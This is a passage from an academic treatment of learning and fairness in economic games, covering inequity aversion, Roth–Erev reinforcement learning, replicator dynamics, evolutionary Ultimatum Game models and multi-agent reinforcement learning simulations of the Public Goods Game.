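Now take the Public Goods Game, with the other three players each contributing 20 points. If the fourth contributes $c$, he earns $44 - 0.6c$ and is ahead of each of the others by $20 - c$. His utility is

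$$44 - 0.6\,c - \beta\,(20 - c).$$

At $m = 0.4$, each point he contributes lowers his payoff by 0.6 and is worth $\beta$ to him in reduced inequality, so he matches the others when $\beta$ is at least 0.6. The general condition is $\beta \ge 1 - m$, which explains why people contribute more when $m$ is higher. At $m = 0.8$, anyone with a $\beta$ of 0.2 or more will match full contributors, so some people who free-ride at $m = 0.4$ will cooperate at $m = 0.8$ with the same preferences.

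The formula also explains why cooperation is so fragile. Suppose one player never contributes and the other three all contribute the same amount. If one of the three contributes a point less, he gains 0.6 points and narrows the free-rider's lead over him, which is worth $\alpha/3$. He also moves ahead of the other two contributors, which costs him $2\beta/3$. He will keep to his contribution only if $2\beta - \alpha$ is at least 1.8. But $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, and $\beta$ is below 1, so $2\beta - \alpha$ is always below 1. One committed free-rider is therefore enough to make the other three abandon any common level of contribution. If free-riders are as common as they were among the students Fischbacher and colleagues studied, only about a quarter of randomly formed groups of four will contain none.

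Punishment can sustain cooperation in the model, but only if the contributors act together. In the earlier group of three full contributors and one free-rider, each point spent on punishment removes 3 from the free-rider. A contributor who punishes alone cuts the free-rider's lead over him by 2 points for each point he spends, but falls a point behind each of the other two contributors. His total disadvantage stays the same and he is a point poorer, so he will not punish. If the other two also punish, each point he spends cuts the free-rider's lead by 2 and removes the 1-point lead he would otherwise have over each of them. This is worth $2(\alpha + \beta)/3$ to him, which exceeds the cost of 1 point when $\alpha + \beta$ is above 1.5. Three such players can punish until everyone has 21.5 points, so even a selfish player would prefer to contribute and get 32.

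The model is worse at explaining antisocial punishment. Suppose a free-rider has 44 points and the others have 24 each. If he spends a point to take 3 from a contributor, his lead over that player grows by 2 and his lead over each of the other two shrinks by 1. His total lead is unchanged and he has lost a point, so no permitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would make him do it. The model also cannot explain why responders in some gift-giving societies reject offers of more than half the sum, because an offer of 60 is worth $60 - 20\beta$ to the responder, which is always positive.

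The acceptance threshold is also a fixed share of the sum, so a responder who rejects 20 points out of 100 should reject 20% of a year's wages just as readily, contrary to what happened in India. Because the formula is linear, it tends to predict extreme choices. A dictator should give half if his $\beta$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, yet many dictators give something in between. In the Public Goods Game, a player who faces three equal contributions should match them exactly or contribute nothing. Only 17 of the 44 students in Zurich filled in their tables in either of these ways, and most of the conditional cooperators contributed a little less than the other players.

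Fehr and Schmidt's formula contains only final payoffs, so it assigns an unequal offer the same value whether or not the proposer could have made a fairer one. It does not describe learning either. Players with fixed weights and correct expectations have no reason to contribute half of their points in the first round and a quarter in the tenth. Explaining this decline requires an account of how players come to expect less of each other or understand the game better. Researchers who build inequity aversion into artificial agents add a learning rule to the formula, so the agents' behaviour depends on both.

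## Where simple learning rules lead

Learners whose only reward is their own points can, like the students, come to free-ride in the Public Goods Game yet keep making generous offers in the Ultimatum Game. Contributing reduces a learner's points in every round, so learners come to avoid it, but proposers may stop making low offers before responders have learned to accept them.

### What a contribution costs

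Suppose a learner in the four-player game contributes either all 20 points or nothing, and keeps no history, so its choice cannot depend on what the others did before. Contributing everything earns it 12 points less per round than contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If the learner becomes a little more likely after each round to make whichever choice has earned more, its contributions will gradually fall to zero. A learner that remembers earlier rounds might not stop contributing, because contributing for as long as the others do can earn more over repeated rounds.

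The learner sees only its total payoff, which also depends on the others. Suppose each of the other three gives 0 or 20 points at random. Together they add 0, 8, 16 or 24 points to the learner's payoff, with a standard deviation of

$$m \cdot \frac{e}{2} \cdot \sqrt{n-1} \;=\; 0.4 \times 10 \times \sqrt{3} \;\approx\; 6.9.$$

If a learner tries each choice once, contributing will pay better in 7 of 64 cases, about 11%. After three rounds of each choice, the 12-point difference is about twice the typical error in the comparison, so the learner will seldom be misled.

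This noise grows with the group if $m$ stays at 0.4. With 12 players, the standard deviation is about 13 points, a single comparison gives the wrong answer 26% of the time, and the learner needs about ten rounds of each choice to see the difference just as clearly. With 100 players, it needs nearly 90. But if the multiplier stays at 1.6 and $m$ shrinks as players join, larger groups are easier to learn in. With 16 players, $m$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is under 4 points, and a full contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 18 points.

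When learners all start free-riding at the same time, they can also fail to detect the benefit for a while. If the other three each cut their contributions by 10 points in the round when a learner stops contributing, the 12 points it saves by stopping are offset by the 12 it loses from their cuts, so its payoff doesn't change.

### Why low offers can disappear first

In a simplified Ultimatum Game, proposers can offer only 50 or 10 points, and responders always accept 50. A responder who rejects 10 gives up 10 points and denies the proposer 90. If a share $y$ of responders accept 10, offering it earns the proposer $90y$ on average, compared with 50 from the equal split. The low offer therefore earns less when $y$ is below 5/9, which means responders reject it more than about 44% of the time.

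A responder loses less on average by rejecting low offers when they are rare. If a share $x$ of proposers offer 50 and the rest offer 10, a responder who rejects 10 loses an average of $10(1-x)$ points per round. That is 5 points when half of the proposers make the low offer and 0.1 points when one in a hundred does. In the Public Goods Game, free-riding gains a player 12 points regardless of how many others do it.

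A standard tool for following such changes is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Writing $\dot{x}$ for the rate of change of $x$, the equation for the share $x$ of full contributors in the Public Goods Game is

$$\dot{x} = -12\,x(1-x),$$

and the two equations for the Ultimatum Game are

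$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(50 - 90y), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)\cdot 10(1-x).$$

In the first equation, the share of contributors falls for every mix of contributors and free-riders, so contributors die out wherever the population starts. In the Ultimatum Game, the result depends on the start. If half of the proposers begin by offering 50 and 30% of responders accept 10, equal offers take over. Acceptance of the low offer stops rising at 38% because nobody makes that offer any more. If half of the responders accept 10 at the start, acceptance passes 5/9 while many proposers are still making low offers, and all proposers end up offering 10.

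In this example, equal offers survive only if at least 64% of responders reject the low offer at first. The share needed falls to about 52% if nine in ten proposers start with the equal offer. Selfish learning can therefore preserve equal offers, but only if many proposers already make them or many responders already reject low ones.

### The Roth–Erev rule

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that a very simple rule could reproduce much of what people do in such games. Their learner has a propensity for each strategy, which is a positive number $a_k$ for strategy $k$. It then repeats three steps:

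1. It picks strategy $k$ with probability $a_k / (a_1 + a_2 + \dots)$.
2. It plays the game and receives a payoff.
3. It adds that payoff to the propensity of the strategy it has just played, and leaves the others as they were.

In their version of the Ultimatum Game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 tenths of the sum, and the responder chooses the highest demand he will accept. The propensities initially add up to 10. If they are equal, each of the nine demands has a probability of 11%. If the proposer then demands 5 and gets it, the propensity for that demand rises from 1.1 to 6.1, and its probability rises to 41%. A rejected demand adds nothing. Once the propensities add up to 1,000, the same success changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. Learning is therefore fast at first and slow later, as psychologists had long observed in people and animals.

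The same rule would lead to free-riding in the linear Public Goods Game, but slowly, because contributing usually brings a positive payoff too, so the learner also reinforces the worse choice. If four such learners choose between contributing 0 and 20 points, the odds that each free-rides rise by only about 40 to 50% every time the number of rounds played doubles. Learning in this game is certain to move toward free-riding, but how fast depends on the rule.

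Roth and Erev compared the Ultimatum Game with two other games in which the subgame-perfect equilibrium also gives almost everything to one side. In the market game, about nine buyers bid for an object that only one seller has. Their public goods game was the best-shot game, not the linear one. One player contributes first, the other responds, and only the larger contribution counts. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best to provide the good alone, in which case the first earns $3.70 and the second $0.42.

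People had played each game ten times against changing opponents. Roth and Erev compared these players' results with those of simulated learners that started with random propensities.

| Game | Subgame-perfect outcome | People by round 10 | Simulated learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Buyers bid nearly the full value | Almost 40% to over 70% of bids at the highest prices, depending on the country | Soon made the highest bid |
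| Best-shot | First player contributes nothing | The most common outcome | First player's median probability of contributing nothing was over 90% by round 300 |
| Ultimatum | Proposer demands nearly everything | Most common demands between 50 and 60% | Most common demand was the highest possible in only 5 of 100 simulations after 100,000 rounds |

Roth and Erev explain that proposers in the Ultimatum Game learn to avoid very high demands faster than responders learn to accept them, because proposers lose far more than responders from a rejection. But the simulated outcomes were often far from equal. After 100,000 rounds, the proposer's most common demand in 41 of the 100 simulations was 7 or more, a demand that leaves the responder 30% or less.

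In a second set of simulations, Roth and Erev estimated the starting propensities from the first two rounds of experiments in four countries. In round 1, the most common demand in all four was half the sum. By round 10 it had risen to 60% in Israel but stayed at half in the United States and Slovenia. The simulated Israelis typically moved to 60% by round 4, while the simulated Slovenians had not done so after 1,000 rounds. Both followed the same learning rule, but 60% of Slovenian proposers had started near an equal split, compared with 37% of Israelis. The simulations matched Japan less well. People there most often demanded 55 or 60% by round 10, but the typical simulation took more than 600 rounds to move away from half.

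These simulations explain why a pattern of offers persists once people bring it to the game, and how small initial differences can grow, but not why people started with equal offers. Roth and Erev suggest that players' first choices already reflect much of what they know and believe about a game.

### How many rounds count

Roth and Erev's main argument is about when to read off a model's prediction. They ran three variants of the rule. In the first, the learner permanently drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. In the second, it experiments by crediting 5% of each payoff to similar strategies, such as demands one step higher or lower. The third keeps this experimentation and adds forgetting by multiplying all propensities by 0.999 after every round, so old payoffs gradually lose influence.

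The three variants behave similarly for the first 1,000 rounds of the Ultimatum Game but differ greatly later. With forgetting, the most common demand after 100,000 rounds was 8 or 9 in 92 of 100 simulations. After a million rounds, it was 9 in all five simulations run that long, so this variant eventually reaches the selfish prediction. But human subjects play perhaps ten rounds, and over ten or a hundred rounds all three stay near the observed offers.

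Roth and Erev therefore argue that a model's predictions for the intermediate term, when fast early learning has given way to slow change, matter more than its long-run predictions. One reason they give is that real situations seldom last long enough to reach the long run. None of the yearly labour markets they had studied went 50 years without a change large enough to make it a different game. Their other reason is that once learning is slow, small influences that the model leaves out can outweigh it, so the model is least reliable in the long run.

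In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) accept that most ultimatum experiments show players who are still learning. But they think predictions about long-run behaviour are more likely to be right than predictions about the path to it, because long-run behaviour often depends only on broad features of the learning process, while the path depends on the details. They would prefer experiments that run long enough to reach an equilibrium.

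Roth and Erev have the better case for people, because few human groups will ever play the same game thousands of times. Their case is weaker for programs, which can quickly play a million rounds in an environment that never changes. An agent's offers after 1,000 rounds may differ greatly from its offers after a million, so a simulation that stops while offers are still changing slowly has not shown that they are stable.

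### Noise and the survival of generous offers

In the replicator equations, acceptance of low offers stops rising once nobody makes them. If even a few players kept making low offers by mistake, responders would keep learning to accept them, so this result would be fragile. Gale and colleagues examined whether generous offers survive such mistakes.

They used a sum of 40 units and let proposers offer any whole number from 1 to 40, with every offer and every threshold equally common at the start. Without noise, the population settled on an offer of 9 units, or 22.5 points out of 100. They then let a small fraction of each population confuse the game with another one and pick a strategy at random. If $\nu$ is that fraction and $\theta_i$ is the probability that a confused player picks strategy $i$, the replicator equation becomes

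$$\dot{x}_i = (1-\nu)\,x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}) + \nu(\theta_i - x_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the payoff of strategy $i$ and $\bar{\pi}$ the population's average. The table gives the most common final offer, converted to points out of 100. The smallest possible offer is 2.5.

| Confused proposers | 10% of responders confused | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
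| 0.1% | 22.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The relative amounts of noise matter far more than the absolute amounts. Noisy proposers keep making low offers, which teaches responders to accept them. Noise among responders keeps some responders' acceptance thresholds high, so low offers remain risky. Offers well above the minimum survive unless responders are much less noisy than proposers.

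A smaller version of the game gives an exact condition. The proposer offers either half of the sum or a quarter, and responders always accept half. Dividing the sum into 4 units, the equal split gives 2 to each, and the low offer gives 3 to the proposer and 1 to the responder. The low offer pays better once more than two-thirds of responders accept it. Let $\nu_P$ and $\nu_R$ be the shares of confused proposers and responders, who choose either option with equal probability. When nearly everyone offers half and the noise is small, the two populations stop changing if

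$$(1-x)(2-3y) = \frac{\nu_P}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad y(1-y)(1-x) = \nu_R\left(y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes $x$ and leaves

$$\frac{\nu_R}{\nu_P} = \frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}.$$

Between one half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is at least $3 + 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the equation has no solution in that range and the population ends at the low offer. Above that ratio, there is a stable outcome in which nearly all proposers offer half and between 50 and 59% of responders would accept less. The low-offer equilibrium is also stable, so the population reaches the half-offer outcome only if it starts in the right region.

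For offers of 50 and 10 points, the same calculation requires responders to be about 18 times as noisy. The low offer earns the proposer more once 56% of responders accept it, and responders who choose at random accept about 50% of the time, so the margin is small. The condition is milder in the game with 40 offers because a proposer can cut his offer by a single unit. Going from 9 units to 8 raises his earnings from 31 to 32 if the responder accepts, so the cut is unprofitable if a little over 3% of responders accept 9 but reject 8.

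The best-shot game shows why responders' weak incentives are only half of the explanation. The second player there also gains only about 40 cents by contributing when the first player doesn't. But the first player also earns only about 40 cents if he contributes, compared with 3.70 dollars if the second player does so instead. Gale and colleagues calculate that he should contribute nothing unless the second player refuses to contribute about 89% of the time. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer who offers an even split still keeps half of the sum, so a much lower rate of refusal is enough to make him raise his offer.

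Responders might be noisier than proposers because they have less at stake. Gale and colleagues assume that people give less attention to a decision when it makes little difference to their payoff. Near the selfish equilibrium, a responder has almost nothing to gain or lose. When the researchers made noise depend on the stakes in this way, responders became two to four times as noisy as proposers, and the final offer was 22.5 points in all 16 versions they tried.

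They warn against taking that number seriously, since it depends on what confused responders do. If confused responders choose thresholds near zero more often, offers end up lower. But offers hardly changed even when up to 95% of the confused players insisted on an equal split. When typical offers are around a fifth of the sum, responders who demand half lose so much that they soon learn to stop.

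The result therefore supports outcomes other than the selfish prediction, but it only weakly supports fairness. An offer of 22.5 is about half of what people usually offer. Once the model has settled, its responders also reject almost nothing, while people reject about 16% of offers. Gale and colleagues reply that people start with higher offers because they bring habits from everyday bargaining, where a refusal can build a reputation or lead to a better deal elsewhere. They add that people may call an outcome fair because learning has led them to it. That may be true, but the model doesn't show that people lack a sense of fairness just because it works without one.

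### Reputation and chance in evolving populations

In evolutionary models, players usually take both roles, and each has an offer $p$ and a threshold $q$ that others may inherit or copy. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, found that populations end up close to $p = q = 0$ if players know nothing about each other. Suppose everyone offers 40 points out of 100. Players who would accept 10 earn as much as players who insist on 40, so the proportions of the two can drift at random. Once enough players would accept 10, those who offer 10 do best and take over.

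Reputation removes this weakness. Suppose proposers sometimes hear that a responder has accepted low offers, and therefore offer him 35 on average instead of 40. He now loses 5 points in every game with a generous proposer, even if nobody in the population makes truly low offers. This gives responders a steady reason to insist on 40 that they lack in the anonymous game. Nowak and colleagues show that even a very small reduction in offers makes the fair strategy stable. Either a fair or a selfish population can then persist, but random disturbances favour the fair one in the long run.

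Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), obtained generous offers without any reputation. They simulated 100 players who all play each other. One player at a time changes strategy, usually by copying another player but occasionally by picking a strategy at random. The chance of being copied is proportional to $e^{w\pi}$, where $\pi$ is a player's average payoff as a fraction of the sum being split, and $w$ sets how strongly payoff affects that chance. If $w$ is 0.1, a player who earns 1 is only 5% more likely to be copied than one who earns 0.5. If $w$ is 100, the player who earns less has practically no chance of being copied.

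When success hardly matters, the average offer and threshold are both close to 50, the average of random choices. As $w$ rises, both fall towards zero, but thresholds fall faster. At intermediate values of $w$, Rand and colleagues found many settings in which average offers lie between 30 and 50 points and average thresholds between 20 and 35, as in human experiments.

They explain each half of the pattern separately. Generous offers can earn more when a population contains many different thresholds. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an offer of $p$ is accepted $p$% of the time, and a selfish proposer earns most by offering 50. Rejecting a low offer helps a player relative to a rival because the rival loses more. This relative advantage matters much less in large groups. According to a calculation that Nowak and colleagues cite, a player in a group of $N$ benefits from rejecting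 only offers below $1/N$ of the sum, which is 25 points in a group of four but only 1 point in a population of 100. In Rand and colleagues' explanation, rejection can therefore spread only if success matters weakly.

Random changes in strategy can also produce fairness even if high thresholds bring no advantage. If a responder with a threshold of 10 picks a new one at random between 0 and 100, it will be higher nine times out of ten, so random change pushes low thresholds up. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, conclude that this kind of bias drives the results of both Gale and colleagues and Rand and colleagues. In an earlier working paper (2021), they rebuilt both models with small changes around the current strategy, which minimizes the bias.

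Rand and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They report similar results when random changes to strategies are small, and point out that the most common strategy in their simulations was generous, which would not follow from averaging selfish strategies with random ones. But a strategy can be common because random change keeps leading back to it. The simulations by Nowak and colleagues used small changes and no reputation, and offers ended near zero, though these simulations also differ from Rand's in how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, found that weak selection also favours fair strategies in a model with separate proposer and responder populations. Models in which reputation gives responders a reason to refuse are more convincing than models in which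 the result depends on where random choices fall.

### Copying others or learning from one's own rewards

The Roth–Erev learner uses only its own payoffs, while players in many evolutionary models copy others who are doing well. Gale and colleagues show that a simple copying rule leads to the replicator equation. Each player occasionally compares his payoff with a randomly varying target and, if the payoff is lower, copies a randomly chosen member of his population. Players with low payoffs copy others more often, so their strategies become less common at exactly the rate the equation gives. Other researchers had derived the same equation from rules in which players reinforce their own successful choices, so in a large population the two kinds of learning can follow the same average path.

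In a small group, imitation and learning from one's own payoffs can differ sharply. When three players contribute 20 points each and one contributes nothing, the free-rider gets 44 and the contributors get 24 each. All four receive the same amount from the pot, so the 20-point gap is exactly what the free-rider kept, and the others' choices add no noise to the comparison. A player who copies the highest earner in the group can therefore start free-riding after one round. A player who learns from his own payoffs has to detect a 12-point difference between free-riding and contributing, while the others' choices make his payoffs vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

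Copying can also lead players to the wrong choice. If $m$ is 1.2, a contributor gets back 24 points for the 20 he puts in, so contributing everything is best for him and for the group. But a free-rider in his group still ends up 20 points ahead of him. Players who copy the highest earner in their group will therefore stop contributing, even though this lowers their payoffs. Players who learn from their own payoffs will contribute more.

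In the Ultimatum Game, a learner can go wrong by copying a lucky result. If 30% of responders accept an offer of 10 points out of 100, a proposer who makes that offer averages 27 points, well below the 50 he could get from an equal split. But the proposers whose low offers were accepted have just earned 90, more than anyone else, so a learner who copies the last round's highest earner will adopt the low offer. He can avoid this mistake by averaging his own results over enough rounds.

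Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, argue that a reliance on copying may partly explain why evolutionary models differ from human behaviour. They cite experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of people's choices of strategy, and others in which people respond to their neighbours' actions but not to their neighbours' earnings. The second finding is more damaging to models of copying, since most of them assume that players can see each other's payoffs. Agents on a grid also begin to cooperate at a lower multiplier when they use Q-learning, which is based on their own rewards, than when they copy each other.

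## Simulations of learning agents in the Public Goods Game

Agents that learn from their own payoffs and keep no record of earlier rounds drift towards free-riding in the Public Goods Game. Many published simulations nevertheless end with agents contributing. Sometimes the agents have learned to play a repeated game, where the argument for free-riding in a single round does not apply. In other cases, the researchers changed the payoffs, or the agents had not finished learning when the simulation stopped.

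### The game as a test bench

Researchers change one setting at a time and compare the result with the single-round prediction. They most often vary the multiplier $r$, and with it $m$. They also vary the group size, the network that decides who plays with whom, what each agent observes, and the settings of the learning rule. A learning agent can also play with other kinds of agents. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) uses the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, played for 25 rounds. Three of the players are simulated conditional cooperators, and the fourth is a learning agent whose task is to nudge them.

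The usual measure is the share of agents that contribute late in the run. Studies of networks often report the lowest multiplier at which contributions survive, and count a lower threshold as a success. These thresholds are easier to judge after dividing by the group size. In groups of five, a multiplier of 4 gives an $m$ of 0.8, which is a mild dilemma, and a threshold of 5 means agents contribute only once it is in their own interest. A high contribution rate can also mislead, because agents have to choose at random some of the time to learn, and an agent that always chooses at random between contributing and free-riding contributes half the time.

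### Q-learning and the repeated game

Most of these simulations use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(z,a)$ of the long-term reward from taking action $a$ in state $z$, where the state is whatever the agent observes before it chooses. After each round, it updates the entry it has just used:

$$Q(z,a) \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,Q(z,a) + \lambda\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\right].$$

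Here $\pi$ is the reward the agent received, $z'$ is the new state, and the last term is the best long-term reward the agent expects from that state. The learning rate $\lambda$ sets how far new experience replaces old, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose an entry is 200, the reward is 32 and the highest entry in the new state is 300. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bracket equals 302 and the entry rises to 210.2. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry but occasionally picks one at random.

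If there is only one state, the agent's choice cannot change what it observes next, so the last term adds the same amount to every action in the long run. In the four-player game with $m = 0.4$, the estimate for contributing 20 points then settles 12 points below the estimate for contributing nothing, whatever the discount factor.

The result can be quite different if the state records whether all four players contributed everything in the last round. Suppose the other three contribute only after such a round. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as in the repeated game between selfish players. An agent rewarded only for its own points therefore learns to contribute if its discount factor is 0.9 and to free-ride if it is 0.3.

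More generally, contributing a point costs $1-m$ now. If it causes $k$ other players to contribute a point each in the next round, it brings back $km$ points one round later. It therefore pays when

$$\gamma k m \ge 1 - m.$$

At $m = 0.4$, this requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 if all three other players respond and 0.75 if two do. If only one responds, contributing is never profitable. The dominance argument holds the other players' contributions fixed, but players who observe the previous round may change theirs in response.

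*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* points out that repetition does not remove the bad equilibria, so a group is not guaranteed to find a cooperative one. *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games* (Herings, Michaelides and Seel, 2026) treats the game as infinitely repeated from the start and defines equilibria for that version. For agents with a memory, these equilibria are a better benchmark than the single-round prediction.

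### Q-learning and imitation on a grid

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent started a game with its four nearest neighbours, and every player contributed one unit or nothing. Before choosing, an agent observed only whether those neighbours included more contributors than free-riders, fewer, or the same number. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor was 0.9, and agents chose at random 1% of the time. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran simulations with agents that tended to copy neighbours who earned more.

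| Agents | Multiplier at which contributions survive | Corresponding $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Copy better-earning neighbours | 4.59 | 0.92 |
| Q-learning | 3.29 | 0.66 |
| Q-learning, with the option of staying out for a payoff of 1 | 2.02 | 0.40 if all five take part |

Some of the imitators contribute because the network lets contributors survive in clusters, where they mostly share pots with each other. Just above the threshold, at a multiplier of 4.60, about 13% of the agents contributed.

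The contributors among the Q-learners were spread evenly over the grid rather than clustered, so the network cannot be protecting them in the same way. They contributed mostly when most of their neighbours were free-riders. In this state, an agent cannot tell whether none or one of its neighbours contributes. If none does, a contributor loses 0.34 units at the threshold multiplier of 3.32. If one does, a contributor gains 0.33 and a free-rider gains twice as much, but free-riding tends to bring back the situation in which nobody contributes and nobody gains. If a contribution leads one neighbour to contribute in the next round, the agent gains 0.66 from it, worth 0.59 after discounting, against the initial loss of 0.34.

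Zheng and colleagues found that contributions disappear when the learning rate is high or the discount factor is low, as one would expect if the agents were playing a repeated game. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes a related result on networks whose links join whole groups of players. As $m$ rises, contributions on these networks jump twice, and far-sighted agents that explore little are more likely to reciprocate.

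Even so, the lower threshold cannot be attributed to Q-learning alone, because the comparison changes both the learning rule and the agents' information. The imitators respond to their neighbours' earnings, and the Q-learners to their neighbours' choices. According to the review, most simulations of Q-learning in the Public Goods Game let an agent observe only its own last action. Running such agents on the same grid, with the same discount factor, would help separate the two effects.

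When agents can stay out, the threshold is low because they begin to contribute almost as soon as a fully cooperative group is worth joining. If all five take part and contribute, each gains $r - 1$, which exceeds the payoff of 1 for staying out only when the multiplier $r$ is above 2. Between 2.13 and 2.50, however, raising the multiplier reduces the share of contributors and increases the share of free-riders.

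Observing the neighbours and valuing the future are not enough to produce contributions. In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained 40,000 agents on a similar grid with policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of an agent's choices directly. Each agent observed how many members of its group of five had contributed and the share of contributors on the whole grid, and the discount factor was 0.99. All 50 runs at each multiplier ended with no contributions when the multiplier was below 5 and full contributions when it was above 5. This matches the single-round prediction, because $m$ reaches 1 at a multiplier of 5. Some contributions appeared below 5 when Yang and colleagues gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random. The setup also differs from the Q-learning study in several other ways, including that all the agents share a single policy, so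 comparing the two studies does not show what caused the different results.

### High contributions from unfinished learning

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, obtained high contributions with no network and no state. Five Q-learning agents each chose whether to contribute one unit, with $m$ at 0.9, so contributing always lowered the contributor's own payoff by 0.1. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the agents contributed 85% of the time after 500 rounds, averaged over 100 runs.

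The agents chose by a rule that makes better-looking actions more likely. If $Q_C$ and $Q_D$ are the estimates for contributing and free-riding, the probability of contributing is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_C - Q_D)/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$, here 0.5, sets how often the agent tries the action that looks worse. An agent with correct estimates would see a disadvantage of 0.1 and contribute 45% of the time. To contribute 85% of the time, it has to overrate contributing by almost a full unit. When Mintz and Fu raised $m$ to 1.1, so that contributing really did pay, the agents reached a similar contribution rate, although correct estimates would have given 55%. They point out that an agent's payoff depends mostly on what the rest of the group does, which makes the small effect of its own choice hard to learn.

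This explains why the estimates are wrong, but not why the errors favour contributing. A likely reason is that agents keep choosing an action that has earned a high payoff and experiment when no action has. If all five contribute, each gains 3.5. An agent whose estimate for free-riding is still 0 will then try it only about once in 1,100 rounds, although it would gain 3.6. If nobody contributes, both estimates are close to 0, so the agent contributes nearly half the time. Groups would therefore leave free-riding quickly and full contribution slowly. At $m = 0.4$ this effect would be much weaker, because five contributors would gain only 1 each. The same agent would then try free-riding in about 12% of rounds and discover that it gains 1.6 by doing so.

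Exploration also affects the contribution rate more directly. As Mintz and Fu raised the temperature, contributions first increased and then fell to 50%, when the agents were choosing at random. In another experiment, agents could die and leave offspring, so the temperature evolved. It rose, fell or settled at an intermediate value depending on the payoff rule. The contributions in this study therefore come from the learner and its settings, and may not last once the agents have tried both actions often enough.

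### When one free-rider spoils the pot

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning in the all-or-nothing public goods game on networks* (Meylahn, 2024) changed the payoff rule. An agent that does not contribute always gets 1. If everyone in the group contributes, each gets a randomly drawn amount $v$, which differs between agents and is at least 1. If anyone does not contribute, the contributors get nothing. Meylahn's examples include a shared water source that a single polluter can ruin.

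In each round, a randomly chosen agent plays with all its neighbours in the network. Agents estimate how likely another player is to contribute by keeping a moving average $x$ of what they have seen. In a group of $k$ players, an agent that knows its own $v$ contributes if

$$v\,x^{\,k-1} \ge 1.$$

Suppose an agent believes that each of the others contributes with a probability of 80%. In a group of four, the chance that all three others contribute is 51%, so the agent contributes if the value of the good, $v$, is at least 1.95. In a group of eight, the chance falls to 21% and $v$ must be at least 4.8, even though the agent trusts each of the others just as much.

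Meylahn proved that on any connected network the agents eventually either all contribute forever or all stop forever. But in simulations on irregular networks, agents in some areas could keep contributing for a long time while others did not. Denser networks, which create larger groups, led to fewer contributions. He suggests building cooperation in small local groups and linking them without enlarging the groups that play together.

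These agents contribute because of the payoff rule, not because the game is repeated, since they look only one round ahead. An agent that expects everyone else to contribute does best by contributing too, so full contribution is an equilibrium even in a single round. The agents therefore have to coordinate, but have no incentive to free-ride when they expect the others to contribute. The network matters because it determines how many others an agent has to rely on. The result that smaller groups do better may therefore not hold in the linear game, where a single free-rider removes only part of the benefit.

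### Agents that learn only where to move

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) fixed in advance which agents contribute. They placed 448 contributors and 192 free-riders on a ring of 64 patches. The contributors produce a resource that spreads to neighbouring patches, and all agents consume it and suffer from crowding. Each agent uses Q-learning to decide whether to stay or move one patch left or right. It observes the resource and the number of agents on its own patch, and how the two neighbouring patches compare. After about 80,000 decisions per agent, they stopped the learning and measured the population's payoff, averaged over ten training runs.

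| Who learned | Benefit from the resource | Cost of crowding | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Free-riders only | 2,997 | 344 | 2,205 |
| Contributors only | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |
| Both, contributors four times as fast | 3,014 | 967 | 1,599 |

The total also subtracts the contributors' fixed production cost of 448. Whenever contributors learned, the population ended up worse off than if everyone had moved at random. Contributors learned to move towards patches with more of the resource and gathered there in clusters. When Zhang and Zhao removed this preference from the learned rules, the clusters disappeared. In some settings, depending on how long the agents had trained, the clusters moved around the ring as bands.

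The study shows that learning can create a second social dilemma on top of the first. An agent that moves to a rich patch gets the benefit, but part of the crowding it causes affects everyone already there. When Zhang and Zhao penalized agents for this effect on others during training, the population recovered much of the loss. The study cannot show how cooperation arises, because the number of contributors never changes.

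### Learners built to cooperate

A designer who wants agents to contribute can also change what they try to maximise. In *SA-IGA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018) gave each agent a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on the group's average payoff and a weight of $1-w$ on its own. The agent changes its behaviour in the direction that raises this combined payoff. It also raises $w$ when it earns more than the average and lowers $w$ when it earns less.

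One contributed point changes the contributor's own payoff by $m-1$ and the group's average by $m - 1/n$. Contributing therefore raises the combined payoff when

$$w > \frac{n}{n-1}\,(1-m).$$

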